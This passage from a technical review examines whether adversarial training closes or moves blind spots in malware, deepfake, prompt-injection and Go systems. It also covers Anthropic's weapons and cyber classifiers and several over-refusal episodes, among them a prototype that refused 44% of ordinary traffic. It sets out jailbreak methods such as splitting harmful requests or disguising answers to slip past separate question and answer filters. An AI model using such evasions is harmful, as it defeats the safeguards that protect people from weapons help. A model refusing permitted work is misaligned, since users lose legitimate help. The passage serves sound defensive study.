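| STL-10 photographs | 51% | 38% |

Even the better results required many false alarms. When the false-positive rate was held to 1%, the verifier caught only 22–29% of the attacks that limited the change to each pixel.

The improvement over the simpler detectors came from adversarial training against informed attackers. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, removing this training raised the share of attacks that got past from 54% to nearly 100%. In the main tests, removing the activation signatures lowered the share slightly, from 57% to 51%. Variety doesn't explain the improvement either, since the verifier began as a copy of the network it was checking. On two of the three image collections, the improvement didn't extend to a kind of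 attack that was absent from the training.

### When variety gives real cover

Training detectors on different data helps when the blind spot comes from a gap in one detector's training set. A detector trained on samples from a particular packer can catch malware that a detector trained without them misses. Different samples from the same source add little, as Carlini and Wagner showed with two halves of one dataset.

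A detector that uses a different method can cover a blind spot that comes from the first detector's method. In Tan and Maxion's tests, a probability-based detector did this for stide. But changing the method or adding more detectors doesn't help when the features they all share no longer contain the evidence.

Detectors are most likely to cover each other's blind spots when they use different features and the change that fools one doesn't help against the other. For example, padding a file changes its bytes but not what the program does, so in principle a behaviour model could still catch it, although the one in the three-layer system was too weak to help. An attacker can also target the second detector separately, for instance by writing malware that checks whether it is in an emulator and does nothing harmful there. The defender gains most if evading one detector makes it harder to evade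 the other, or if the attacker has to make the malware less harmful to evade both.

Only a certified guarantee provides cover that doesn't depend on how the detectors' misses overlap. If a company blocks every file that either of two detectors flags, and one of them is monotonic, the pair keeps that detector's guarantee against padding. The other detector can still catch malware that the monotonic one misses.

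## Does training a detector on attacks against itself close blind spots or move them?

Training a detector on attacks against itself usually closes the blind spots that those attacks exploit. It often helps against other attackers who make the same kinds of change, but an attacker who can make different changes succeeds almost as often as before, by exploiting blind spots that already existed and that the training didn't close. Less often, training makes other attacks more successful. The clearest examples come from deepfake detectors tested on pictures from an unfamiliar source.

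### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training adds a search for attacks to ordinary training. Madry, Makelov and colleagues set it out as a "min-max" problem in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Let *x* be a training example with label *y* and attack set Δ(*x*). Let *f* be the detector and *L* the loss, a number that grows as the detector's answer gets worse. Training looks for the detector that achieves

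min E[ max *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) ],

where the maximum is over every altered version *x*′ in Δ(*x*), E is the average over the training examples, and the minimum is over the detector's possible weights. In practice, training alternates between the two problems:

1. Take a small batch of training examples.
2. Search each example's attack set for the version that the current detector gets most wrong (the inner search).
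3. Adjust the detector's weights slightly to reduce the loss on those versions (the outer update).
4. Repeat with the next batch, searching again because the detector has changed.

The linear detector in the earlier worked example flags programs that score 4 or more. The malicious program scored 7, but its author could lower that to 3 by adding three harmless features. The inner search finds this version because no other set of additions scores lower. The outer update then raises the weights of all six features in it. If each weight rises by 0.4, the altered program's score goes from 3 to 5.4, and the detector flags it. But a harmless backup tool has two of the same features, so its score rises from 3 to 3.8. Another update of that size would raise it to 4.6 and cause a false alarm. The harmless programs in the training data push the weights back down, so the final weights are a compromise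 between catching altered programs and avoiding false alarms.

For images, the usual inner search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts with a random change to the image within the allowed limit. It then repeatedly adjusts each pixel's value slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and brings any value that has gone past the limit back within it. Programs need a different search, because most small changes to a program's bytes would break it.

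A method that needs less computation is to generate the attacks once, against the original detector, and add them to the training data. But those attacks exploit the original detector's weaknesses, and the retrained detector may have others. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, notes that adding attacks to the data this way gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack. Madry and colleagues point out that a network trained on attacks made against similar networks still fails against PGD attacks that use full access to it. Some of the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also been trained on fixed attacks.

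Searching for attacks during training gives no guarantee either. *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) says a detector would be "perfectly robust" to the attacks in the attack set if it had almost no loss on any version in that set. But the search may miss the worst version, and the detector may do worse on new inputs than on its training examples. The attacker may also make a change that the defender left out of the attack set.

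### A fair test of a repair

Rerunning the old attack after retraining shows only whether the detector now stops that attack. To find out whether the training did more, a defender needs an attack that was not used in training and can adapt to the retrained detector. If this attack succeeds less often than it did before retraining, the training also closed blind spots it did not target. If the success rate stays the same, the training helped only against attacks like the ones it used. If the rate rises, the training moved the weakness.

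A comparison of a detector before and after retraining must hold the false-positive rate fixed, because a detector that flags more of everything also stops more attacks. In *Phantomware*, Rullo (2026) retrained a malware detector using artificial examples of malware families with only five real files each. The detector then caught 558 of 570 later files, up from 510, but its false-positive rate rose from under 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. Rullo didn't compare the two versions at the same false-positive rate, so some of the improvement may have come from flagging more files.

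Rullo also notes that few studies have tested adversarial training as a defence against malware, and that some of those studies used the same attacks for training and testing.

A new attack may use a different selection of the changes included in training, or it may use changes that training never included. This difference explains much of the apparent disagreement between recent studies.

### Two unrelated attacks on one detector

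Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested two very different attacks on AdvDA, a detector that turns each Windows program into an image and classifies the image with a neural network. To keep up with drift, AdvDA retrains every month on 500 recent files and a fixed collection of older ones. The researchers tested it on the following month's malware, for five months in a row.

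The first attack, PGD, changes the pixels of the image with full knowledge of the network. The second, MalGuise, changes the program itself by rerouting some of its internal calls through added code, without affecting what the program does. It uses the detector's score to choose which calls to reroute.

For PGD, the researchers generated new attacks throughout training. MalGuise is much slower, so they ran it before training, against the undefended detector. They then tested each trained detector by running both attacks against it. They set every detector's threshold on the same harmless files, at false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. They attacked only malware that all the detectors had caught. The table gives averages over the months and thresholds. "Small" PGD can change each pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range, and "large" PGD by up to 8/255.

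| Trained on | Small PGD succeeds | Large PGD succeeds | MalGuise succeeds | Unaltered malware caught | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 1× |
| MalGuise, recent files | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 3.2× |
| MalGuise, recent and older files | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 76.8× |
| Small PGD, recent files | 28.6% | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 3.0× |
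| Small PGD, recent and older files | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 3.8× |

Training on altered versions of recent malware cut the MalGuise attack's success rate by more than half and barely affected detection. It did nothing against PGD, but that attack had succeeded every time before the training, so the training did not create this blind spot.

Training on PGD didn't reliably help against MalGuise. MalGuise succeeded between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time against the PGD-trained versions, compared with 12.9% against the undefended detector. Its success rate varied so much from month to month that these differences mean little, so there is also no good evidence that PGD training made the detector more vulnerable to MalGuise. Li and colleagues say the training didn't transfer because PGD changes every pixel slightly, while MalGuise changes a few parts of the image.

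Training against one attack gave little protection even against a stronger version of it. A detector trained on small PGD changes to both recent and older files stopped nearly all attacks of that size, but large PGD changes succeeded 75.9% of the time.

The 100% figure is weak evidence of the danger from real malware authors. PGD alters the image that the detector makes from a program, and there may be no working program that produces the altered image. MalGuise does produce working programs, but AdvDA was an easy detector to defend against it, since MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time against another detector. The experiment is good evidence that protection against one attack need not extend to another, but the effect could be larger or smaller for two attacks that both produce working malware.

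The detector in the third row is the worst one to use, even though it looks the safest against MalGuise, because it misses 69% of malware that nobody has altered. If the attack success rates held for all the malware each detector catches, MalGuise's users would get about 39% of their files past the undefended detector, 34% past the one trained on recent files, and 70% past the one trained on both recent files and altered malware. Li and colleagues replaced the original older malware with altered versions, and they suggest that the detector ended up training on files that resembled neither ordinary malware nor recent malware. Keeping the originals as well might have avoided part of this loss, but they didn't test that.

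Monthly training took about 14 minutes without a defence and 46 minutes when it included altered recent malware. Altering the older malware too raised the time to 18.4 hours, nearly all of it spent running MalGuise.

### A better search over the same changes

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results with Android malware in *REPLICANT*. Their attackers could disguise a malicious app only by adding pieces of code taken from harmless apps. The attack program, also called REPLICANT, learns by trial and error which pieces to add and when to submit the result. It trains on a substitute detector, then uses what it has learned against the real one, which returns only "malicious" or "harmless".

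The researchers first tested REPLICANT on detectors that hadn't been hardened, using 1,764 combinations of substitute and target. These covered seven kinds of model and three sets of features, with a limit of 20 queries per app. REPLICANT succeeded on 78.8% of apps, using an average of 7.4 queries. When the substitute had the same design and features as the target, these figures were 96.6% and 3.6. Across all the combinations, APG, the best of the earlier attacks, succeeded on 65.2% of apps. Choosing pieces at random succeeded on 59.4%, which means much of the attacks' success came from the pieces available rather than from skill in choosing them.

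What REPLICANT had learned carried over to new detectors much better than the apps it had made did. Apps that had fooled the substitute detector got past the target detector only 43.3% of the time.

To harden the detectors, McFadden and colleagues ran 15 rounds of attack and retraining. In each round they trained a new version of REPLICANT with full access to the current detector. They collected every successful disguise it found while learning, including the clumsy early ones. They then added these disguises to the training data and retrained the detector. For comparison, they hardened other copies of the detectors using APG, which at each step picks the piece of code that lowers the detector's score most and so tends to reuse the same few pieces.

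The table shows average success rates for both attackers after the 15 rounds, with full access to the hardened detectors.

| Detectors trained against | REPLICANT succeeds | APG succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training against REPLICANT protected the detectors from APG better than training against APG did. This meets part of the test for closing blind spots, because APG played no role in that training and could adapt to the finished detectors. But the researchers didn't compare the detectors at the same false-positive rate. The two attackers also used the same pieces of code and differed only in how they chose them.

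A neural network called HCC was an exception to the averages. After training against REPLICANT, it still let through 51.2% of APG's apps, about the same as the 46.6% it let through after training against APG.

The number of new disguises REPLICANT found also depended on how much practice the defender gave it. With the same amount in every round, it found hardly any after the fifth. When the defender doubled the practice every five rounds, REPLICANT kept finding new disguises through all fifteen. A defender who stopped when the new disguises first ran out could have thought that the detector had no blind spots left, when the attacker only needed more practice.

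### When attackers gain new changes

The protection was much weaker against changes that weren't included in training. McFadden and colleagues repeated the experiment with only half of the pieces of code available for training. When the attacker had the same half, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time against detectors trained on its own attacks. They then gradually gave the attacker the other half. With the full set, REPLICANT succeeded 91.3% of the time against those detectors and 96.1% against detectors trained on APG's attacks. The advantage of varied training had fallen from about 41 percentage points to 5.

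This agrees with the results for PGD and MalGuise, where training gave much better protection against the changes it included than against others. The linear example suggests why. If no training attack adds help text, the attacks don't push its negative weight towards zero, and an attacker who discovers that weight can still exploit it. A monotonic detector avoids this problem, but its ordinary accuracy is lower.

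Ordinary retraining can also weaken the protection. McFadden and colleagues updated the detectors every month for three years with 400 newly labelled apps. They tested the detectors against versions of REPLICANT trained only once, at the start, with full access to the original detectors. F1, the score used earlier for MalSets, is averaged here over the three years.

| Treatment | F1 | REPLICANT succeeds |
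|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates only | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| 15 rounds of hardening only | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardening, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Hardening, then updates with new attacks each month | 49.0 | 0.6% |

The monthly updates that kept the hardened detectors accurate also let a previously blocked attacker back in, unless the updates included new attacks. So a company that hardens a detector once and then maintains it normally could lose much of the benefit without noticing.

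The lowest attack success rates in this table understate the risk because those attackers couldn't adapt to the detectors. The hardened detectors stopped 99.9% of these old attacks, but an attacker that could adapt to them succeeded about 10% of the time.

### Deepfakes from an unfamiliar source

The strongest sign that this training can make things worse comes from a study of deepfake detectors, which identify pictures where software has altered or replaced a face. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, trained five detectors on one collection of real and fake faces, then tested them on that collection and on another whose fakes were made by a different method.

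They used three attacks, all with the same limit on how far each pixel could change. FGSM changes the whole picture in a single step, PGD takes several smaller steps, and FPBA also targets the patterns of fine and coarse detail that some deepfake detectors rely on. The researchers made the altered pictures before training, and these always formed a fifth of the training set.

Without adversarial training, attacks made against a detector of the same design succeeded 85.7% of the time on the familiar collection. Training on all three attacks cut this to 1.1%. Serrano and colleagues call this a white-box test, but they made all the test attacks against the original detectors. The result therefore shows that the old attacks rarely worked against the adversarially trained detectors, not that an attacker with access to those detectors would fail.

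They also held out each attack in turn and trained the detectors on the other two. The table shows the held-out attack's success rate before and after this training.

| Attack left out of training | Familiar pictures, before | Familiar pictures, after | Unfamiliar pictures, before | Unfamiliar pictures, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 29.7% | 65.1% | 68.1% |
| FGSM | 71.7% | 29.7% | 48.4% | 55.5% |
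| FPBA | 85.8% | 35.7% | 45.5% | 64.1% |

On familiar pictures, the training also gave some protection against the attack left out of it. On unfamiliar pictures, all three attacks became more successful after the training. Even training on all three attacks raised their average success rate on unfamiliar pictures from 53.0% to 59.1%.

A general loss of accuracy doesn't explain this, because the retrained detectors were slightly better at telling unaltered real and fake pictures apart in the unfamiliar collection. Their area under the curve rose from 79.8% to 82.1% when training included all three attacks. But the success rate counts every attacked picture that a detector gets wrong, which can include pictures it would have got wrong without the attack. The researchers also didn't match false-positive rates, so some of the increase could come from a shift in the balance between false alarms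 and misses. The result is evidence that adversarial training can do harm, but it doesn't separate the movement of blind spots from these other effects.

Serrano and colleagues think the detectors learned to recognise the traces left by particular attacks, and their more detailed results support this. Detectors trained only on PGD let through at most 0.3% of PGD attacks on familiar pictures, but between 7% and 43% of FGSM attacks, even though FGSM is the weaker attack against an ordinary detector. A defence that had learned to ignore small pixel changes in general should have done better against FGSM. Training on a fixed list of attacks makes it easy for a detector to rely on these traces, because they never change.

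### Why variety matters more than number

Rullo tested whether more attacks make a better training set. The detector, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, had been trained on only five files from a malware family called Vflooder, and it detected one of the family's next ten. Rullo used 11 automated attacks to alter the five files, then retrained the network separately on each attack's successful results.

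One attack produced only five altered files, and retraining on them raised the number caught to ten out of ten. After retraining on 49 files from another attack, the network caught only four. It also caught only four after retraining on 55 files combined from three of the less helpful attacks. The 49 files lay close together in the network's internal representation, so most of them were redundant as training examples.

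These results are rough because each family had only ten test files. The best attack also differed between families. The attack that did poorly for Vflooder produced five altered files for a family called Mira, and retraining on those five let the detector catch all ten of Mira's test files. A defender couldn't have known in advance which attack to use, and running all 11 took about 655 minutes per family, not counting any check that the altered programs still worked.

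Training against REPLICANT also seems to work better because its disguises are more varied. McFadden and colleagues collected them throughout its learning, when it was still trying many combinations, whereas APG kept returning to a small group. The variety made a large difference to the plain linear detector. After 15 rounds of training against APG, it still passed every app that APG altered, but after 15 rounds against REPLICANT it passed about 10% of them.

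Adding variety helps only up to a point if the training set can hold a limited number of attacks. Serrano and colleagues used all three methods to attack all five deepfake detectors, then trained each detector on the mixture. Attacks made on a detector of a different design then succeeded 6.2% of the time, down from 20.1% when the training attacks had come from a single design. But attacks made on a detector of the same design succeeded more often, 5.2% of the time instead of 1.1%, and one detector let through 21% of FPBA attacks. Attacked pictures still made up only a fifth of the training set, so each of the 15 combinations of method and detector supplied little more than 1% of it. The researchers suggest that too many sources can harm training. A larger share of attacked pictures might have avoided the problem.

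### What robustness costs

Adversarial training lowers accuracy when it makes the detector give up useful evidence. Ilyas and colleagues described patterns that are useful but fragile. The inner search reverses these patterns wherever it can, so the detector learns to rely on them less, even though they would still have helped with unaltered inputs.

A detector trained against a larger set of attacks has less evidence it can rely on. Li and colleagues found that AdvDA caught 70.3% of unaltered malware without adversarial training, 66.6% after training on small PGD changes to all its malware, and 57.5% after training on large ones. In return, large PGD attacks succeeded only 12.1% of the time. A defender who tries to cover every possible change could end up with a detector that misses too much unaltered malware to be useful.

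The accuracy lost to adversarial training also depends on the model's capacity, meaning how complicated a rule it can learn. A linear detector gives each feature one weight for all programs, so if attackers can add help text, it can protect itself only by treating help text as weaker evidence that any program is safe. A more flexible model can still treat help text as a good sign in programs that show no suspicious behaviour. Madry and colleagues found that capacity matters for adversarial training, and *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* proposes increasing it as a defence.

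The seven Android detectors mostly fit this explanation. The table gives their F1 in the first month after training, before drift had much effect, and the attackers' success rates after the detectors were trained against REPLICANT.

| Model | F1 before | F1 after | REPLICANT succeeds | APG succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 81.7 | 73.7 | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| Linear, designed to resist evasion | 78.7 | 60.8 | 8.9% | 9.3% |
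| Random forest | 83.3 | 81.8 | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 79.4 | 80.1 | 7.2% | 17.2% |
| Neural network (RAMDA) | 80.9 | 79.6 | 16.0% | 14.0% |
| Neural network (HCC) | 82.3 | 81.7 | 18.2% | 51.2% |
| Neural network trained by trial and error (DRMD) | 76.8 | 65.9 | 7.6% | 8.8% |

Both linear models lost a lot of accuracy, while the random forest lost little and resisted both attacks best. Three of the neural networks also kept nearly all their accuracy, but DRMD lost 11 points. Flexibility alone therefore doesn't prevent a loss of accuracy.

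Hardening the detectors lowered their average F1 from 80.4 to 74.8. Over three years, however, the hardened detectors averaged slightly higher F1 than the originals (29.5 compared with 26.7), perhaps because training on disguised apps had prepared them for some of the ways malware would change. Both three-year scores are poor, so hardening doesn't replace regular updates.

F1 doesn't show whether the lost accuracy came from missed malware or from false alarms, and defenders often have a strict limit on false alarms. When Rullo retrained on the results of all 11 attacks, misses fell by about a factor of ten for most families, but the false-positive rate rose, exceeding 10% for three families. At that rate, a company scanning 999,000 harmless files a day would get about 100,000 false alarms. If the company raised the threshold to reduce them, it would lose some, and possibly all, of the extra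 detection.

### Retraining to remove false alarms

A defender could try to free up some of the false-positive budget by retraining the detector on harmless inputs it wrongly flags. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested this on prompt-injection detectors. These detectors often flag harmless messages that discuss security, such as a request for help writing instructions that resist an attack.

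Shire and Kim trained two small language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, as detectors, then added 419 such messages to their training data. They tested the resulting detectors on new messages that researchers had written for the test and on messages about similar subjects from public collections.

| Detector | Written for the test, before | Written for the test, after | Public collections, before | Public collections, after |
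|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% | 0.1% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 1.2% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The figures are false-positive rates at a fixed threshold. Retraining almost eliminated false alarms on messages like the ones added to the training data. On messages from public collections, it made no real difference for DeBERTa, and DistilBERT's improvement varied too much between training runs to be sure of. Adding 100, 200, 300 or 419 messages made no consistent difference. Both detectors looked as accurate as before on the ordinary test data, so a defender who checked only that data and the specially written messages would have thought the problem was solved.

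This experiment was about false alarms and involved no adaptive attacker, but the repair had the same limitation as training on a fixed list of attacks. It worked on examples made much like the training examples. Shire and Kim didn't try adding harmless messages directly from the public collections, which might work better.

Changing the threshold couldn't solve the problem either. Without the added messages, no threshold kept F1 at 95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the harmless messages from public collections. With F1 at that level, the lowest rates were about 23% for DeBERTa and about 28% for DistilBERT. DeBERTa confidently misclassified nearly a third of all the harmless security messages as attacks, giving them scores above 0.9.

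These messages were chosen to be difficult, and DeBERTa flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless messages. But a company whose customers often write about security could tolerate few more false alarms. Adversarial training could easily cause more, because it teaches the detector to flag more text that resembles an attack, and harmless discussion of attacks uses many of the same words.

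## Does repeating attack and repair eventually run out of blind spots?

In a simple game, repeated attack and repair can reach a point where no new attacks appear, but the attacker may still succeed at a steady rate. In more realistic tests, new attacks have kept appearing. After nine rounds of hardening, a superhuman Go program still lost most of its games to a newly trained attacker at a moderate search setting. Anthropic has redesigned its filters for weapons-related requests several times. Testers now find serious weaknesses less often, but that doesn't show how many remain.

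### A game that patching can't win

Suppose attackers have three families of malware. A detector has to flag another 0.5% of harmless files for each family it catches, and the company running it will accept a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The detector can therefore catch two families but not all three.

The detector starts by covering A and B, so attackers use C. The company retrains it to cover C and, to stay within the budget, drops A, which nobody is using. Attackers switch to A. The company covers A and drops B, so attackers switch to B. The company then covers B and drops C, which leaves the detector covering A and B again. Every repair stops the latest attack, but an attacker who keeps up with the changes nearly always succeeds.

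The company would do better to choose at random, for each file, which family to leave uncovered. An attacker who knows the method but can't predict the choice then succeeds on one try in three, whichever family they use. No other mix does better, because one family is always uncovered. The three families' chances of being uncovered add up to 1, so at least one of them must be a third or more. In general, a detector that can cover *k* of *n* equally harmful families can hold the attacker's success rate to

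1 − *k*/*n*.

If an attack from family A does twice as much harm as one from B or C, the company should leave A uncovered 20% of the time and B and C 40% each. The expected harm per try is then the same for every family.

Random coverage limits the damage but doesn't remove the blind spots. An attacker who can try three times has a 70% chance of succeeding at least once, and eight tries raise that to 96%. If there are ten families and the detector can cover only two, even a single try succeeds 80% of the time. The company can end the cycle of attack and repair only by finding better evidence, such as features that let it cover all three families at a false-positive rate of 1%.

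### Training against every earlier attack

Patching goes round in circles partly because the company forgets old attacks. The "double oracle" method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003, keeps them. An "oracle" here is a procedure that finds one side's best reply to the other. The method works like this:

1. Each side keeps a list of the strategies it has used so far.
2. Calculate the best random mix for each side, as if the two lists were complete.
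3. Search all possible strategies for each side's best reply to the other side's mix.
4. Add any reply that does better than the current mix, and repeat until there are none.

In the example with the three malware families, the detector initially covers A and B, and the attacker knows only A.

| Round | Detectors on the list cover | Attacks on the list | Attacker's success rate | Added next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
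| 1 | AB | A | 0 | Attack C |
| 2 | AB | A, C | 1 | Detector AC |
| 3 | AB, AC | A, C | 0 | Attack B |
| 4 | AB, AC | A, B, C | 1/2 | Detector BC |
| 5 | AB, AC, BC | A, B, C | 1/3 | Nothing |

The process ends with the same random mix as before. The attacker's success rate was zero in rounds 1 and 3 only because the attacker hadn't yet tried the attack family that would work. The search runs out of new attacks in round 5, and the attacker still succeeds a third of the time.

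The method always ends if each side has a finite number of strategies, because every round before the last adds at least one new strategy. However, *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) shows that the number of rounds can grow exponentially in some games. For games with infinitely many strategies, *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) proves that the process approaches the best mixes of strategies but may never reach them. It ends after finitely many rounds if both sides accept a result within a small margin of the best.

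Malware detection is technically a finite game, but the number of possible one-megabyte files has about 2.4 million digits. The proofs also assume that each side can find its best reply. Real attackers and defenders use training or search, which may miss the best reply, so a search that finds nothing new may have got stuck while blind spots remain. In the 15 rounds of hardening against REPLICANT, for example, new disguises seemed to run out, but more appeared after the defender gave the attacker more training.

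### Nine rounds of Go

Go is a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any person, but in 2022 researchers trained an attacker that beat it in 97% of games. The attacker loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones, then capturing the ring before KataGo detects the danger. Novices can easily learn to defend against this "cyclic" attack.

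In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of removing the weakness. They trained new attackers against each defence, and these attackers could run the defended network on any position but couldn't see its weights. They also varied how much KataGo searched before each move, measured in "visits". KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

KataGo's developer had introduced one of these defences in December 2022, by starting a small share of KataGo's training games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. New attackers still beat it, and one of them used a completely different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. In February 2024 the developer added positions from two of the new attacks to the training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker,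 which beat the May 2024 version in most games.

The second defence was repeated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained the defender until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new defender. The defender played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, so it would not forget how to play ordinary Go. In the third defence, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original type was causing the vulnerability.

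| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example positions (December 2023) | Two-stone trick | 512 | 91% |
| Example positions (December 2023) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Example positions (May 2024) | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Final attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
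| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds helped, and with a reasonable amount of search the final defender beat all the earlier attackers in nearly every game. But the ninth attacker, whose training used 26% as much computing as the defender's, won 42% of games against it at the highest search setting. The fresh attacker had not taken part in the rounds, and its training used less than 5% as much computing as the defender's. It won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move but 4% at 4,096, and training it further didn't seem to help. Extra search therefore protected the defender well against the fresh attacker, but not against the ninth attacker, which had developed alongside it.

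The results during the rounds were also misleading. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did rather badly against the defenders they trained on, which could have suggested that few successful attacks were left. But the ninth attacker could beat all the defenders, including those three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three earlier attackers had got stuck in training, and that the defenders they faced were no more robust than the final one.

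All nine attackers used some form of the cyclic attack. They varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it, changes that make little difference to a person. The defender learned to handle each variation without learning the general rule that rings can be captured. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as repairing the defender.

### Why Go should have been easier

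Go is a favourable test for a defender. The attacker can only make legal moves, so the attack set is small and exactly known. The defender already plays much better than any person, and the researchers knew in advance which weakness to remove. Ordinary strength and robustness also don't conflict in principle, because a perfect Go player would have both. A detector usually has to give up some accuracy to become more robust, and it has to stay within a false-positive budget, which has no equivalent in Go.

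The failure in Go is therefore a warning for detectors, but the win rates don't carry over to them. The attackers played a huge number of games against a copy of the defender that never changed or blocked them. KataGo also learned mostly by playing against itself, which may have left it with little experience of strange positions. Tseng and colleagues suspect this is why so many Go programs share the weakness. A malware detector learns from files that many different people wrote, so it may have different gaps.

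The experiments are better evidence about how to judge a series of repairs than about whether blind spots eventually run out. A defender can beat every attack from earlier rounds and still fail against a slight variation, and a weakness may remain after the test attacker stops finding it. Tseng and colleagues still thought a fully robust Go program might be possible, because defending against any fixed attack took little compute. They suggested finding faster ways to generate varied attacks, or using PSRO, a training method that extends the double oracle idea to neural networks. They tested KataGo only up to its May 2024 version, so their results don't show whether later versions are vulnerable.

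### Anthropic's weapons filters

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case of repeated testing and repair in a deployed detector. They check conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how they were trained. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of rules for what to allow and block. A language model then generated harmful and harmless examples from the rules, and software rewrote these examples in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks.

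Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype. About 183 actively took part, and Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. It offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that would make the prototype answer all ten test questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model. None of the 113 submitted reports contained one. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

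Anthropic then added many more harmless categories to the constitution, reset the thresholds and switched to a smaller model. The new version blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for Claude alone. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. It refused less than the prototype partly because it filtered only for chemical weapons. The improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic when it covered the prototype's wider range of topics.

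In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four entrants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told entrants whether each answer was good enough, and Anthropic made no repairs during the week.

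### What the redesigns achieved

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general weaknesses that further testing revealed. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. The filters missed these attacks because one filter checked only the question and the other checked only the answer.

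Anthropic replaced the pair with an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the question. This used 50% more computing, so the next version screened everything with a classifier that needs little computing and used a stronger one to check whatever the first flagged. The final version does the first screening with a probe, a simple detector that reads Claude's internal activity while Claude writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines their scores.

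In the table, a weakness is serious if a single attack method got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. The compute figures are relative to the older pair of filters.

| System | Serious weaknesses | Test queries | Per 100,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
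| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

These redesigns let the filter run with much less computing without making refusals more common. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to computing. Repair therefore doesn't always add false positives. Here the defender improved the detector by giving it evidence it had lacked.

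The evidence that the final system is the most robust is weaker, because it rests on finding only one serious weakness in 198,000 queries. At the old filters' rate, that many queries would have revealed 3.7 on average, but if finds were independent, there would still have been about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The three newer systems together had eight serious weaknesses in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helped. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds, so the rates aren't perfectly comparable.

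### Repairs under pressure

Anthropic's more recent repairs show more clearly how fixing a blind spot can increase false alarms. In June 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5, a model with classifiers meant to block help with cyberattacks. Within days, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the classifiers and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. The company argued that the bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

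The 99% figure covers only the reported method, not attacks adapted to the new classifier. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

For biology, by contrast, the company at first blocked almost every question. In August it rewrote the rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier, which cut blocked requests by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but gave no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change opened any gaps. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could also see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions.

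Broad blocking can make a model much less useful. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which Fable 5 scored 93% on graduate-level science questions. Its score fell to 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures.

### What a defender's own tests can miss

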